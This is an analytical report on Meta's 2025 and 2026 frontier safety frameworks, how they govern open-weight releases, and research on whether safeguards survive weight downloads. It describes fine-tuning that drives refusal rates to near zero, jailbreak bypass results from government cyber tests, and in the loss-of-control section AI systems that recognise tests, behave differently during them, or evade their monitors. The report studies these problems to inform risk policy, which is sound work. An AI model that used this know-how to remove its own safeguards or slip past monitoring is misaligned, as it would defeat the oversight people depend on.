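On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had voluntarily delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quoted him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said that no security incident had prompted it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its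 next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was moving more than a hundred additional employees from building models to safety and security work, and that it could extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

Anthropic's delay is evidence that a company can hold back without a rule forcing it to. It is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do under more pressure, because the company chose the length and can end the delay at any time. Amodei still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he thinks it can be built safely. He proposed a law requiring companies to wait before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Nolan put that wait at perhaps 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic will try 14 days.

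Amodei and Zuckerberg both worry about falling behind foreign developers. Zuckerberg wants to publish model weights, while Anthropic gave up weeks of its lead partly to make sure nobody else could get its weights.

### How independent graders scored the policies

METR, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute have each assessed Meta alongside three closed developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In its December 2025 edition, METR credits Meta with all nine common elements, including the evaluation timetable it had found missing in March. Only five other companies, including those three, had all nine.

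SaferAI, the French nonprofit behind the comparison by Stelling and colleagues, scores the content of the policies using 65 criteria for how a company identifies, analyses, reduces and governs risk. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers companies' wider conduct. A panel of independent experts grades them in six areas, including safety frameworks, current harms, governance and information sharing, on the US university scale, where an A is worth 4 points.

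| Company | METR, December 2025: elements present | SaferAI, July 2025: overall score | AI Safety Index, December 2025: overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 of 9 | 35% | C+ (2.67) |
| OpenAI | 9 of 9 | 33% | C+ (2.31) |
| Google DeepMind | 9 of 9 | 20% | C (2.08) |
| Meta | 9 of 9 | 22% | D (1.10) |

Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind on SaferAI's ratings and much lower on the Index. The most likely explanation is that SaferAI graded companies' written policies, and Meta's was fairly specific, whereas the Index also covered what companies did. SaferAI's result is more relevant to Meta's decision rule, and it does not support the idea that an outcome-based policy is necessarily weaker than a capability-based one. Anthropic and OpenAI scored well above Meta and Google DeepMind, but not much above a third of the available marks.

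The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a pause in advanced AI development, so its choice of what to grade may favour companies that share its concerns, even though the graders are independent. The scores also date from 2025, when Anthropic still had its commitment to pause and Meta had not yet replaced its framework.

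## Do safeguards hold once anyone can download the weights?

Under its 2025 framework, Meta could release a high-risk model if it added safeguards that reduced the risk to moderate. The main technical objection to Meta's position is that most safeguards stop working once people have the weights. Some safeguards run alongside the model, so a user with a copy can leave them out. Others come from training, and further training can remove them. If the objection is right, Meta should judge an open-weight release by what the model can do without its safeguards.

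The evidence from 2025 and 2026 strongly supports the objection for trained refusals, but the evidence is less clear for keeping dangerous material out of the training data.

### What an operator can do, and what survives a download

*Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reviews safeguards for open-weight models. AISI's researchers considered content filters and other add-on programs trivial to disable, but still useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse. The table compares the main safeguards.

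| Safeguard | Closed service | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | Run on every request | Run only if the user chooses to keep them |
| Monitoring | The operator can look for abuse across all accounts | The developer cannot see private use |
| Identity checks and account bans | The operator can refuse, limit or remove a user | Can apply to the first download, but not to copies that people pass on |
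| Withdrawal | Ends access for everyone | Slows the spread, but existing copies still work |
| Later fixes | Reach all users at once | Reach only users who choose to update |
| Labels on AI-generated content | The operator can add them to every answer | Users can leave them out or remove them |
| Trained refusals | Users can sometimes get around them, but cannot alter the model | Come with the file, but users can remove them |
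| Dangerous material left out of training | The model lacks the knowledge | The model still lacks it, unless someone teaches or supplies it |

OpenAI used two of these options in April 2025, after it updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models. Outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasted this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. OpenAI could not have reversed that release in the same way.

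Removing safeguards from a very large model takes expertise and expensive hardware, but one skilled team can publish its altered version for everyone else to download. Casper and colleagues report that people have altered thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They also report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This shows that people modify open models to cause serious harm and share the modified versions, although this harm is not one of the catastrophic outcomes in Meta's framework.

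### Meta's four examples on a copied file

Meta gave four examples of safeguards in 2025, and they hold up differently once someone has copied the weights.

Safety **fine-tuning** comes with every copy of a model, but users can undo it with further training, sometimes by accident. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, cites research showing that ordinary, harmless training data can weaken a model's safety training. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its clinical notes could weaken its safeguards this way without noticing.

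Misuse filtering and response protocols work when Meta runs the model on its own servers. Meta can publish a filter with the weights, and businesses building products will often want one, but someone who wants dangerous help will not run it. A response protocol also requires Meta to find out about an incident, and even then Meta can do little except warn people and stop offering the weights.

Sanctions screening and location blocking can control who downloads the weights from an official site, but they have no effect on a copy that a user uploads elsewhere or sends to someone in a blocked country. Licence terms have a similar weakness. Concordia AI and Z.AI found that restrictions on the original model do not reliably carry over to modified versions that people upload.

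**Staged release** lets a developer see how people use a model before publishing its weights. The developer can give early access to security teams or vetted researchers, then offer the model through an API, and publish the weights last. Z.AI did roughly this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, citing the risk of misuse. The developer can stop at any point before publication, and defenders keep the benefit of any repairs they have made by then. Once the weights are published, the model itself is no safer than if the developer had released them on the first day.

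Researchers are looking for options between open and closed release, such as keeping part of a model on the developer's server while the rest runs on the user's machine. According to Casper and colleagues, attackers can easily reconstruct small missing parts of small models, and nobody knows how much of a large model a developer would have to withhold. Constant communication between the server and the user's machine also slows the model down.

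In section 5.2 of its 2025 framework, Meta listed "more advanced methods for performing post-release monitoring of open source AI models" as research it still had to do. This gap in monitoring was significant because Meta also wrote that it needed to observe models in use to judge whether its safeguards and the framework itself were working.

Methods for monitoring open models have improved only a little. Researchers can sometimes work out which original model an altered version came from, or hide a mark in the weights that identifies copies. Concordia AI and Z.AI wrote in November 2026 that both methods can be defeated with some effort and that monitoring of open models was still underdeveloped. They also suggested looking for clues in how people abuse similar hosted models, which would reveal kinds of misuse but not who was misusing a downloaded copy.

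### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Developers of open models had often measured safety by how frequently the released version refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) argued that this tests the wrong model, because a determined attacker will modify it first. They therefore modified a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b as an attacker would. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

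The team first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on specialist material and on using a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

The altered model improved substantially in biology, partly because it had stopped refusing. On written questions about creating biological threats, the released version scored zero because it would not answer, while the altered version beat the expert baseline of about 20%. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On OpenAI's biology tests, it beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one test and scored lower on the others. On further tests run with help from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works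 on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a web browser.

The extra training did little to improve the model's hacking ability. The altered model scored below o3 on every test, and no model could break into the simulated networks without hints. The altered model failed mostly because of weak general skills, such as managing its time and using tools, rather than a lack of security knowledge. OpenAI estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. That might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but so many failures on a live network would probably attract attention.

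OpenAI had judged o3 below its High threshold. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the altered versions of gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

OpenAI's decision to release the model therefore depended little on its safeguards. The first step had removed the trained refusals, and OpenAI published the model because it was not capable enough to be very dangerous without them. A month earlier, OpenAI had treated a closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High capability in biology. It could still offer ChatGPT Agent because it controlled access, but the same worst-case reasoning would presumably have stopped it from publishing the weights.

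The study may have underestimated what an attacker could do. The researchers had fairly little training data, used simple tools, and did not try putting back the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out before training. OpenAI was also assessing a model it wanted to release, although outsiders ran some tests and commented on the work. But the researchers did not alter the rival open models in the same way, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss-120b added to what those models could already do.

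Despite its limits, this kind of test is much more informative for an open-weight release than a refusal rate. When Casper and colleagues wrote their survey, they knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Training cannot bring out knowledge that a model never had. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model is a more durable safeguard. The team, from AISI, the nonprofit EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, built several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, training some on a full collection of text and others on the same collection without documents related to biological threats.

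To find those documents among hundreds of millions, they first searched for suspicious terms. The strictest filter discarded every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main collection. In a milder version, a small AI classifier checked the flagged documents during the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

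The researchers then attacked the models by training them on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of material that had been filtered out, over 10,000 steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best defences that developers add after training. The filtered models also did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. Harmless further training quickly undid the add-on defences but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

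This is the best evidence that a safeguard can survive a download, but it comes with several limits:

- **Supplied information:** the filtered models could answer questions about biological threats when the researchers put the relevant text in front of them, as a search tool might. A second defence helped, but nothing the team tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.
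- **Size:** the models were tiny by current standards. Nobody has shown publicly that the result holds for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, which might piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless sources.
- **Measurement:** the tests covered factual knowledge related to biological threats, which is only a rough guide to whether a model could help someone make a weapon.
- **Cost to honest users:** the filters were deliberately broad and removed many harmless documents, so a biologist might find the model less useful.

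O'Brien and colleagues reasonably replied to the first of these limits that someone who can find a dangerous document can read it without the model, so the model may add little. But novices may not understand what they find, and Meta's own list of enabling capabilities included summarising technical material for non-experts, a skill that filtering leaves in place.

OpenAI got less encouraging results when it filtered hazardous material out of the training data for gpt-oss-120b and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. The model still did as well in biology as its general ability would predict, compared with a closed OpenAI model trained without that reduction. This does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because reducing biology text is much milder than removing nearly everything on a subject. Casper and colleagues concluded that the results depend heavily on how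 developers filter, and noted that companies rarely disclose how much they remove.

Casper and colleagues found that filtering works when developers remove a whole field of science, but much less well for narrow topics or for general behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. They considered it an open question whether filtering can limit hacking, because offensive and defensive skills are so closely linked. Filtering could therefore help with Meta's biological outcomes, but it offers much less for the three cyber outcomes.

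Data filtering is also hard to fit into Meta's 2025 procedure, which relied on adding safeguards after a worrying test result. Filtering has to happen before training, so Meta might have to retrain the model from scratch. AISI's researchers still named it as one of the two most important techniques for open models. The other was an audit with full access to the weights, because testers who can only send questions cannot see what a modified model would do.

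### Safeguards designed to resist tampering

Other researchers try to protect a model after its main training so that further training does not easily bring back dangerous abilities. The papers that introduce these methods often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other teams attacked the same methods, the best held for only several hundred steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the same figure. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

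The gap exists partly because designers usually defend against a few kinds of attack, while attackers can choose any method. Even much stronger safeguards might not be enough. Casper and colleagues estimated that thousands of steps of retraining could take minutes and cost tens of dollars, though finding suitable training material may be a bigger obstacle. Since enough retraining can undo any safeguard, they thought the realistic goal was to make removal burdensome.

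The problem does not yet appear close to a solution. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the real-world effectiveness of these techniques is "a key evidence gap". Concordia AI and Z.AI reported in November that some methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge had only hidden it. They also described a newer idea, tested only at small scale, in which developers train certain abilities into separate parts of the model and leave those parts out of the release. Encrypting a model so that only authorised hardware can run it was also unproven for the largest models.

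Concordia AI and Z.AI cited evidence that the gap between what a model does with its safeguards intact and what it can do without them grows with model size. If so, a refusal score would become a poorer guide to what a model can do without safeguards with each larger generation. On this evidence, Meta could not rely on any known safeguard added after training to make a high-risk model safe to publish.

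### What government testers found

Government tests in 2026 showed that people did not always need to remove safeguards to get potentially dangerous help from an open model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.AI model, for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used publicly known tricks to get around its refusals. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software flaws without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did. CAISI added that these results set only a lower limit on how easily people could misuse the model, because users can remove an open model's refusals altogether.

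CAISI and AISI then tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, in the days before the planned release of its weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any part of the attack. The simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route in, so the result applies to small, poorly protected organisations.

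AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the best open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The open models were also cheaper to run. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model was less capable. Safeguards largely did not hinder the testers.

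The gap gives defenders a few months to use the best closed models to fix their systems before attackers can run comparable models without safeguards. AISI did not predict whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed in April.

### How much difference open weights make

Meta's defenders can point out that safeguards on closed services can fail too. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open-weight models, acknowledges that even heavily protected closed models remain susceptible to jailbreaks. Some closed developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, and Concordia AI and Z.AI note that this can override its safeguards. For the biology tests in their own study, OpenAI's researchers compared gpt-oss-120b with a version of o3 that did not refuse, to represent what a determined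 attacker might get out of a closed service.

The measured extra risk from some open releases has also been small. OpenAI found that another open model already matched or nearly matched the unaltered gpt-oss-120b on most biology tests. Kimi K3 was less capable than the best closed models, and four publicly available closed models had already completed the same simulated attack. People's ability to remove the safeguards mattered less for these models, because withholding the weights would have denied attackers little.

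However, the testers switched off some of the closed American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. An attacker using the public versions would have faced filters and might have lost their account, while one who downloaded Kimi K3 would have faced neither obstacle. Comparing abilities alone therefore understates what an open release offers attackers. The operator of a closed service can also detect and fix a jailbreak, but a publicly shared copy without safeguards remains available.

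Concordia AI and Z.AI accept part of Meta's case. They recommend only light checks for open models well below the frontier and the most intensive checks for any that exceed the best closed models. But they would set the danger threshold at a lower level of ability for an open release than for a closed one, because the developer cannot add protection later. Z.AI publishes open-weight models itself, so the stricter limit would apply to its own releases.

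## What did Meta change when it rewrote the framework in 2026?

Since April 2026, Meta's policy has required it to test any model it plans to publish against people who can retrain that model. The same rewrite replaced the instructions "stop development" and "do not release" with instructions to go ahead once safeguards are good enough. Meta called the new version "significantly updated and more rigorous" when announcing it. That is a fair description of the tests, but a less fair one of what Meta promises to do when a model does badly on them.

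The new text ends with Meta's log of the main changes. The log omits some changes that matter for open weights, including the retraining tests and a new baseline for deciding which dangers are new. The table compares the old and new texts directly.

| Clause | 2025 framework | April 2026 framework | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Models that match or exceed the most advanced ones (in the appendix, only those that exceed them) | Models likely to pass Meta's earlier models or the most advanced ones in a risk area, or to equal one Meta has judged dangerous without safeguards; also any model above a set amount of training computation | Tighter |
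| Test for high risk | Significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Deployment could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Similar |
| Response to high risk | "Do not release"; add safeguards to reduce the risk to moderate | "Deploy with mitigations", once Meta has confirmed that they reduce the risk to moderate or lower | Softer wording, similar rule |
| Test for critical risk | The model would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | The same, or further development could substantially contribute to a scenario | Tighter |
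| Response to critical risk | "Stop development" | "Develop with mitigations" | Looser |
| Effect of safeguards on the rating | Could lower it | None; Meta judges the remaining risk separately | Tighter |
| Access to dangerous models | A few experts (critical) or a core research team (high) | "Heightened access controls", with no limit on who has access | Looser |
| Areas of risk | Cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control | Tighter |

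The clearest improvement is that the framework covers more models. It now covers a Meta model that is likely to be better at hacking or biology than Meta's earlier models, even if it trails OpenAI's best. It also covers any model whose training exceeds 10^26 arithmetic operations, whatever the model can do.

### "Uniquely enable" becomes "substantially contribute"

In the glossary of the April 2026 framework, a model contributes substantially to an outcome if it is "a material factor" in it, and uniquely enables the outcome if it is "an essential controlling factor".

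Meta wrote in its log that "substantially contribute to" had replaced "uniquely enable" as the main standard for both high and critical risk. This overstates the change, because in 2025 significant uplift was already enough for a high rating. A material factor and a significant uplift are hard to tell apart, so the threshold for high risk probably changed little.

A model can now reach a high rating more easily, though. In 2025 Meta designed its first tests to check whether a model had all the enabling capabilities for a scenario. The new tests for cyberattacks include whether a model can automate any single step that currently holds attackers back. This largely answers the Center for AI Policy's complaint that a model could help with one important step without being noticed.

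The new standard also works better when two developers have equally capable models, because each model can be a material factor in what a group of novices achieves with it, even though neither is unique.

The meaning of "critical" has shifted more. In 2025 it meant an extreme amount of help. It now also covers a model that could contribute substantially to a threat scenario before Meta deploys it, for instance because someone steals the weights, Meta's staff misuse it, or it acts on its own. High and critical therefore differ partly in when the danger arises. But a thief who takes the weights of a high-risk model gets much the same help as someone who downloads them after a release. How many high-risk models count as critical will depend on how likely Meta thinks theft is, and Meta gave no figure for that.

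### What replaced "stop" and "do not release"

For high-risk models, the new instruction changes little in practice. The old instruction, "Do not release", already allowed Meta to publish a model once safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. The 2026 text is slightly stricter because Meta must also validate the safeguards.

Meta gave two versions of the rule for critical models. The table of thresholds allows development to continue only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", a phrase Meta did not define. The explanation below the table is stricter, allowing development to continue only when Meta's risk assessments are complete and validated safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. Under that version, Meta would still have to halt a project until the work was done. However, Meta no longer says outright that it will stop, the commitment that had set it apart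 from the other eleven companies in the comparison by Stelling and colleagues.

Meta also removed the procedure that let staff lower a model's rating from critical to high by finding a further barrier to the catastrophe. It now aims for scenarios that cover the whole path to an outcome instead of one essential part. Its testers can still consider obstacles such as restricted materials or laboratory access when they judge a model.

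Meta also removed the sentence about benefits that had left some doubt about whether a very useful high-risk model could get an exception. The new framework still discusses benefits in general terms, but its conditions for deploying a high-risk model don't take them into account.

Meta now rates a model's risk before taking safeguards into account, which brings it closer to OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A model that is dangerous without its safeguards stays "high" even after they are added, and Meta must protect its weights accordingly. But Meta lists open release as a form of deployment, and the rule for high-risk models does not exclude it. On paper, Meta could tighten access to a model's weights because of what the model can do, decide that its safeguards were sufficient, and then publish the same weights. Whether that could happen in practice depends on how Meta tests the safeguards.

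### Testing a model that anyone can retrain

Meta set the tests according to who will be able to do what with the model. For hacking, it described three levels:

- **Internal use and continued development:** testers assess the base model.
- **Meta's own products and API access:** testers also give the model extra software and tools, to draw out abilities that a plain chat would not show.
- **Open weights, or an API that allows fine-tuning:** testers do all of this and then fine-tune the model to see how much better it gets.

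The last requirement extends beyond hacking. If Meta is considering publishing a model's weights, it "will engage in domain-specific capability training", meaning it will train the model further on the dangerous subject to estimate the most the model could do. OpenAI did essentially the same with gpt-oss-120b before releasing it. Meta may also train away the model's refusals, and may test it in combination with other models by splitting a task into parts.

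Meta's 2026 framework tests safeguards against the attackers it expects for each type of release. For a closed release, it assumes an attacker who can send requests through an API and knows the best ways to get around refusals. For an open release, it also assumes adversaries "capable of modifying model behavior through continued training". In 2025, Meta had promised only to consider how people might enhance a published model, giving the tools and scaffolding available at the time as an example.

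If applied strictly, these rules come close to restoring "do not release" for open weights. Meta can release a high-risk model only if its safeguards hold against a competent attacker who keeps training it, and no known safeguard added after the main training holds for long. The softer wording would then mostly benefit closed releases, which can rely on filters and monitoring. This is an inference, since Meta never wrote that a high-risk model must stay closed.

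Meta's rewritten framework doesn't specify how much effort its testers must make. It names no budget, no amount of training data and no level of skill beyond "competent", whereas OpenAI's researchers assumed a computing budget of at least a million dollars. A brief attempt at fine-tuning could therefore meet Meta's requirement and miss most of what a determined group would achieve in a year.

### Two baselines

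Meta fixed the "net new" criterion, under which progress in AI could have removed a danger from the list of outcomes. The baseline is now existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI".

The cyber scenarios changed in the same direction. In 2025 Meta compared the cost of an AI-assisted attack with black-market prices, which would fall as criminals adopted AI. The 2026 version instead uses the cost or time an attack would require if frontier AI did not exist.

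But Meta did not make the same change to its definition of an uplift study, where the control group may still use "existing AI models". In a hypothetical example, 10 of 100 novices can complete a task with textbooks and the internet, 40 can do it with a free model that is already available, and 43 can do it with Meta's new model. The new model adds 33 successes compared with a world without AI, but only 3 in a study that lets the control group use the free model, as Meta's definition allows.

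The definition of "substantially contribute" does not specify which of these figures Meta should use. The problem may not arise for every model, since uplift studies are only one of several in-depth tests, but they come closest to measuring real help. Part of the old rising baseline therefore remains. Meta could remove it by adding a second control group without AI.

### The limit for hacking

In 2025 Meta had declined to publish numerical limits because the science was not ready. In 2026 it gave several, mostly as examples.

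Meta first tests a model's hacking ability on simple capture-the-flag challenges, each with one target and few defences. It measures pass@10, the chance that the model solves a challenge at least once in ten independent attempts. If the model scores below 75% in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower, and it needs no harder tests for now. If the model reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high and will not go ahead with the planned deployment until it has finished testing the model on more realistic tasks.

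The limit is lower than it sounds. If a model solves a challenge with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − p)^10. This reaches 75% when p is about 13%, so a model that fails 87% of its attempts can trigger the harder tests. However, very different models can have the same average. A model that always solves three quarters of the challenges and never solves the rest also scores 75%.

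Ten attempts is a reasonable allowance for a service that monitors its users, but someone with the weights can try as often as they can afford to run the model. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts scores about 65% on Meta's measure, which is below the limit, but it would succeed more than 99% of the time if given fifty attempts. This matters mostly when attackers search public code for flaws, because failed attempts there alert nobody.

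The realistic tests decide whether the high rating stands. For attacks on company networks, Meta's example is a model that completes at least one difficult challenge from start to finish, within ten attempts, without setting off any alert from standard defences. For software flaws, the example is working code that exploits a critical vulnerability in a popular program. The condition about alerts can let a dangerous model avoid the high rating, because many victims have no one watching for alerts, and an attack that sets them off can still succeed.

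The same model can get two different ratings, because these ratings apply to one form of deployment at a time. Suppose a model's best category score is 60% as it stands, 70% with extra tools and 80% after fine-tuning. Meta could put it into WhatsApp without further hacking tests, but would have to run the realistic ones before releasing the weights.

### What a 40% floor means for a downloadable model

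Biology has a different kind of limit, which applies to the safeguards of a model that is already above moderate. Meta's example uses BioTIER, which tests whether a model refuses requests for information that could help someone develop a biological weapon. At least 80% of the answers must be refusals or otherwise safe, or at least 40% when testers attack the safeguards with a typical set of methods.

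Under the 2026 framework, a model can pass while giving unsafe answers to 20 in 100 requests from people who simply ask, and 60 in 100 from people who use known tricks. Meta wrote that it may raise this minimum standard where a model's abilities or the form of deployment increases the risk. A model may also do better than the minimum. Muse Spark, which Meta released the same week, refused 98% of requests on one bioweapons benchmark, according to Fortune (2026).

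Even on a closed service, a 40% floor is low. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance of a safe answer, someone who tried three times would get at least one unsafe answer about 94% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may refuse some questions every time. A closed operator can also notice repeated attempts and close the account, while someone with the weights can keep trying indefinitely.

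It is harder to say what counts as a typical attack. Meta's general rule for open weights is meant to stop adversaries who retrain the model, so the set of attacks should include fine-tuning. A high-risk open model would then almost certainly fail, because refusal rates fall to nearly zero after the kind of training OpenAI tried on its own model. If the set contains only clever prompts, the model could pass, but its score would measure only how it responds to people who haven't modified it.

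Meta did not say which reading it intends, but it promised that its report on each model will list and justify the attacks it used. Outsiders should be able to tell which reading is right once a report is out. For a model with published weights, the 40% figure is useful only if Meta measures it after retraining.

### Loss of control

Meta described several ways developers could lose the ability to evaluate or monitor an AI system. The system might recognise tests and behave differently during them, or it might disable or evade its monitors.

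Meta first checks whether a model has reached certain checkpoints, such as consistently completing software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more, or carrying out a second, conflicting task without doing much worse on the one it was given. A model that reaches a checkpoint goes on to harder tests, such as whether it can do the research of a senior engineer improving AI at Meta, or fool a monitor with high consistency.

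Meta looks at how a model tends to behave as well as what it can do. For models that have already reached a checkpoint, its example limits are at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, and at most 50% on a test of misaligned behaviour by AI agents. A model could misbehave in half of the test cases and still meet the second limit, which is a low standard for a system that can do skilled work unsupervised. Meta described the figures as illustrative and open to revision.

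None of these tests treats open weights separately. The planned safeguards include detecting suspicious behaviour before and during deployment, which Meta can do for a model on its own servers. But someone who downloads the model can run it without monitors, so it has none to evade. The scenarios don't cover this case, because Meta defined the outcome as something the AI system does to its monitors.

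Meta also named two areas that it considers too immature for thresholds. One is machines, such as drones, that AI controls without human supervision. The other is nuclear and radiological weapons. Meta argued that the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting the materials, which a model cannot supply. This argument is part of the explanation that Stelling and colleagues had found missing in 2025.

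### Who decides, and what outsiders can see

In 2025 an unnamed "leadership team" approved releases. The 2026 framework gives the job to the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk, who reports to the chief AI officer. Together they assign the risk rating before safeguards. Either can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve a deployment, although Meta wrote elsewhere in the framework that the chief AI officer must approve.

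Naming the decision-makers makes it easier to hold someone responsible. It also concentrates the decision, because neither needs agreement from anyone outside Meta. Employees can report breaches of the framework anonymously, and Meta promised to protect them from retaliation. But the reports go to the chief AI officer and the director as well as Meta's internal governance staff, so the people who approved a release would learn of complaints about it.

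Outsiders get more information than before. Meta promised a preparedness report for each closed or open release of a frontier model, covering its test results, safeguards, reasons for deployment and known weaknesses in the testing. Meta may leave out trade secrets, but should explain the omissions where it safely can. If it later releases a closed model openly, it must update the report. This rule is useful for open weights because an assessment of a model behind Meta's filters is weak evidence about the same model without them.

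In August 2026 Zuckerberg also said Meta would give its independent board the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release met them. He encouraged other companies to do something similar.

The board is better placed than the chief AI officer to resist commercial pressure, but the essay doesn't make clear how much power the board has over individual releases. A review could mean a veto beforehand or a discussion afterwards, and only a veto would help with open weights. Zuckerberg also acknowledged that Meta is founder-controlled, so its directors oversee the person with the most say over whether they keep their seats. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks other people were discussing. The new arrangement will be tested if the board takes one of those risks more seriously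 than he does.

### The promise that disappeared and the October framework

Meta removed its 2025 sentence about continuing to release models openly, and this removal is not listed in the change log. In the 2026 version of the same paragraph, Meta still presents transparency as a benefit of an open approach. But it now lists model weights last among the things it shares, after research papers and preparedness reports, and says it shares weights only when doing so is "consistent with the processes set out in this Framework".

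The old sentence stated an intention, so Meta broke no commitment by dropping it. The new wording suits a company that decides model by model whether to release the weights. The April announcement also fits that approach, since Meta applied the standards equally to open models, controlled API access and closed models. By August Zuckerberg was promising to "resume releasing some open source models soon", which confirmed that there had been a gap in open releases but did not commit Meta to opening every model.

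Meta cited the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework when it released the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026. It wrote that open weights "carry their own considerations", that it had therefore given the model additional safety training, and that the model met the framework's thresholds for release. For both the considerations and the framework, it linked to a post called "Developing capable models responsibly".

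Meta did not give the thresholds in the announcement or explain how the October policy differed from April's. The phrasing suggests a change of emphasis, though this is a guess from one sentence. In April a model that met a threshold was dangerous enough to need safeguards, whereas in October a model had to meet the thresholds to be released, which sounds more like the release criteria Zuckerberg had put before the board.

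Under the April rules, a central question is whether Muse Spark Open needed its extra safety training to reach moderate risk, because users can undo that training. If it did, the rating would hold only until somebody retrained a copy. If the model was already at moderate risk, the training was a sensible precaution for ordinary users. The announcement does not settle this, though Meta published a model card with detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon".

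## Which models has Meta opened or kept closed, and on what grounds?

Since April 2026, Meta has kept the weights of each new best model private at launch and has published weights only for smaller or slightly older models. Safety and competition could explain this equally well, because the most capable model is usually the most dangerous and is also the one rivals would most like to copy. The individual releases help to separate the two motives, though not completely.

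| Model | Launch | Form of release | Risk finding or reason on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Open weights | Meta found no plausible route to a catastrophic cyber outcome |
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | Closed, in Meta's own assistant | High for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, moderate or lower after them |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Open weights, standard open-source licence | Part of a renewed push for American open models |
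| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September 2026 | Closed at launch | Meta had not decided whether to publish the weights |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October 2026 | Closed, through an API and Meta's coding product | Security and performance |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | Open weights, Meta's own licence | Met the thresholds for release, with extra safety training |

### Llama 4 and the letter of July 2025

Meta released the weights of two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, two months after it published the 2025 framework. Their model card covered both of the framework's risk areas. Meta tested whether the models could automate cyberattacks or find and exploit security flaws, and concluded that they did not plausibly enable a catastrophic cyber outcome. For chemical and biological weapons, it described the kinds of test it used but gave no scores. The card did not place the models at any of the framework's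 three risk levels, so Meta seems to have used the framework's method without publishing a decision under it.

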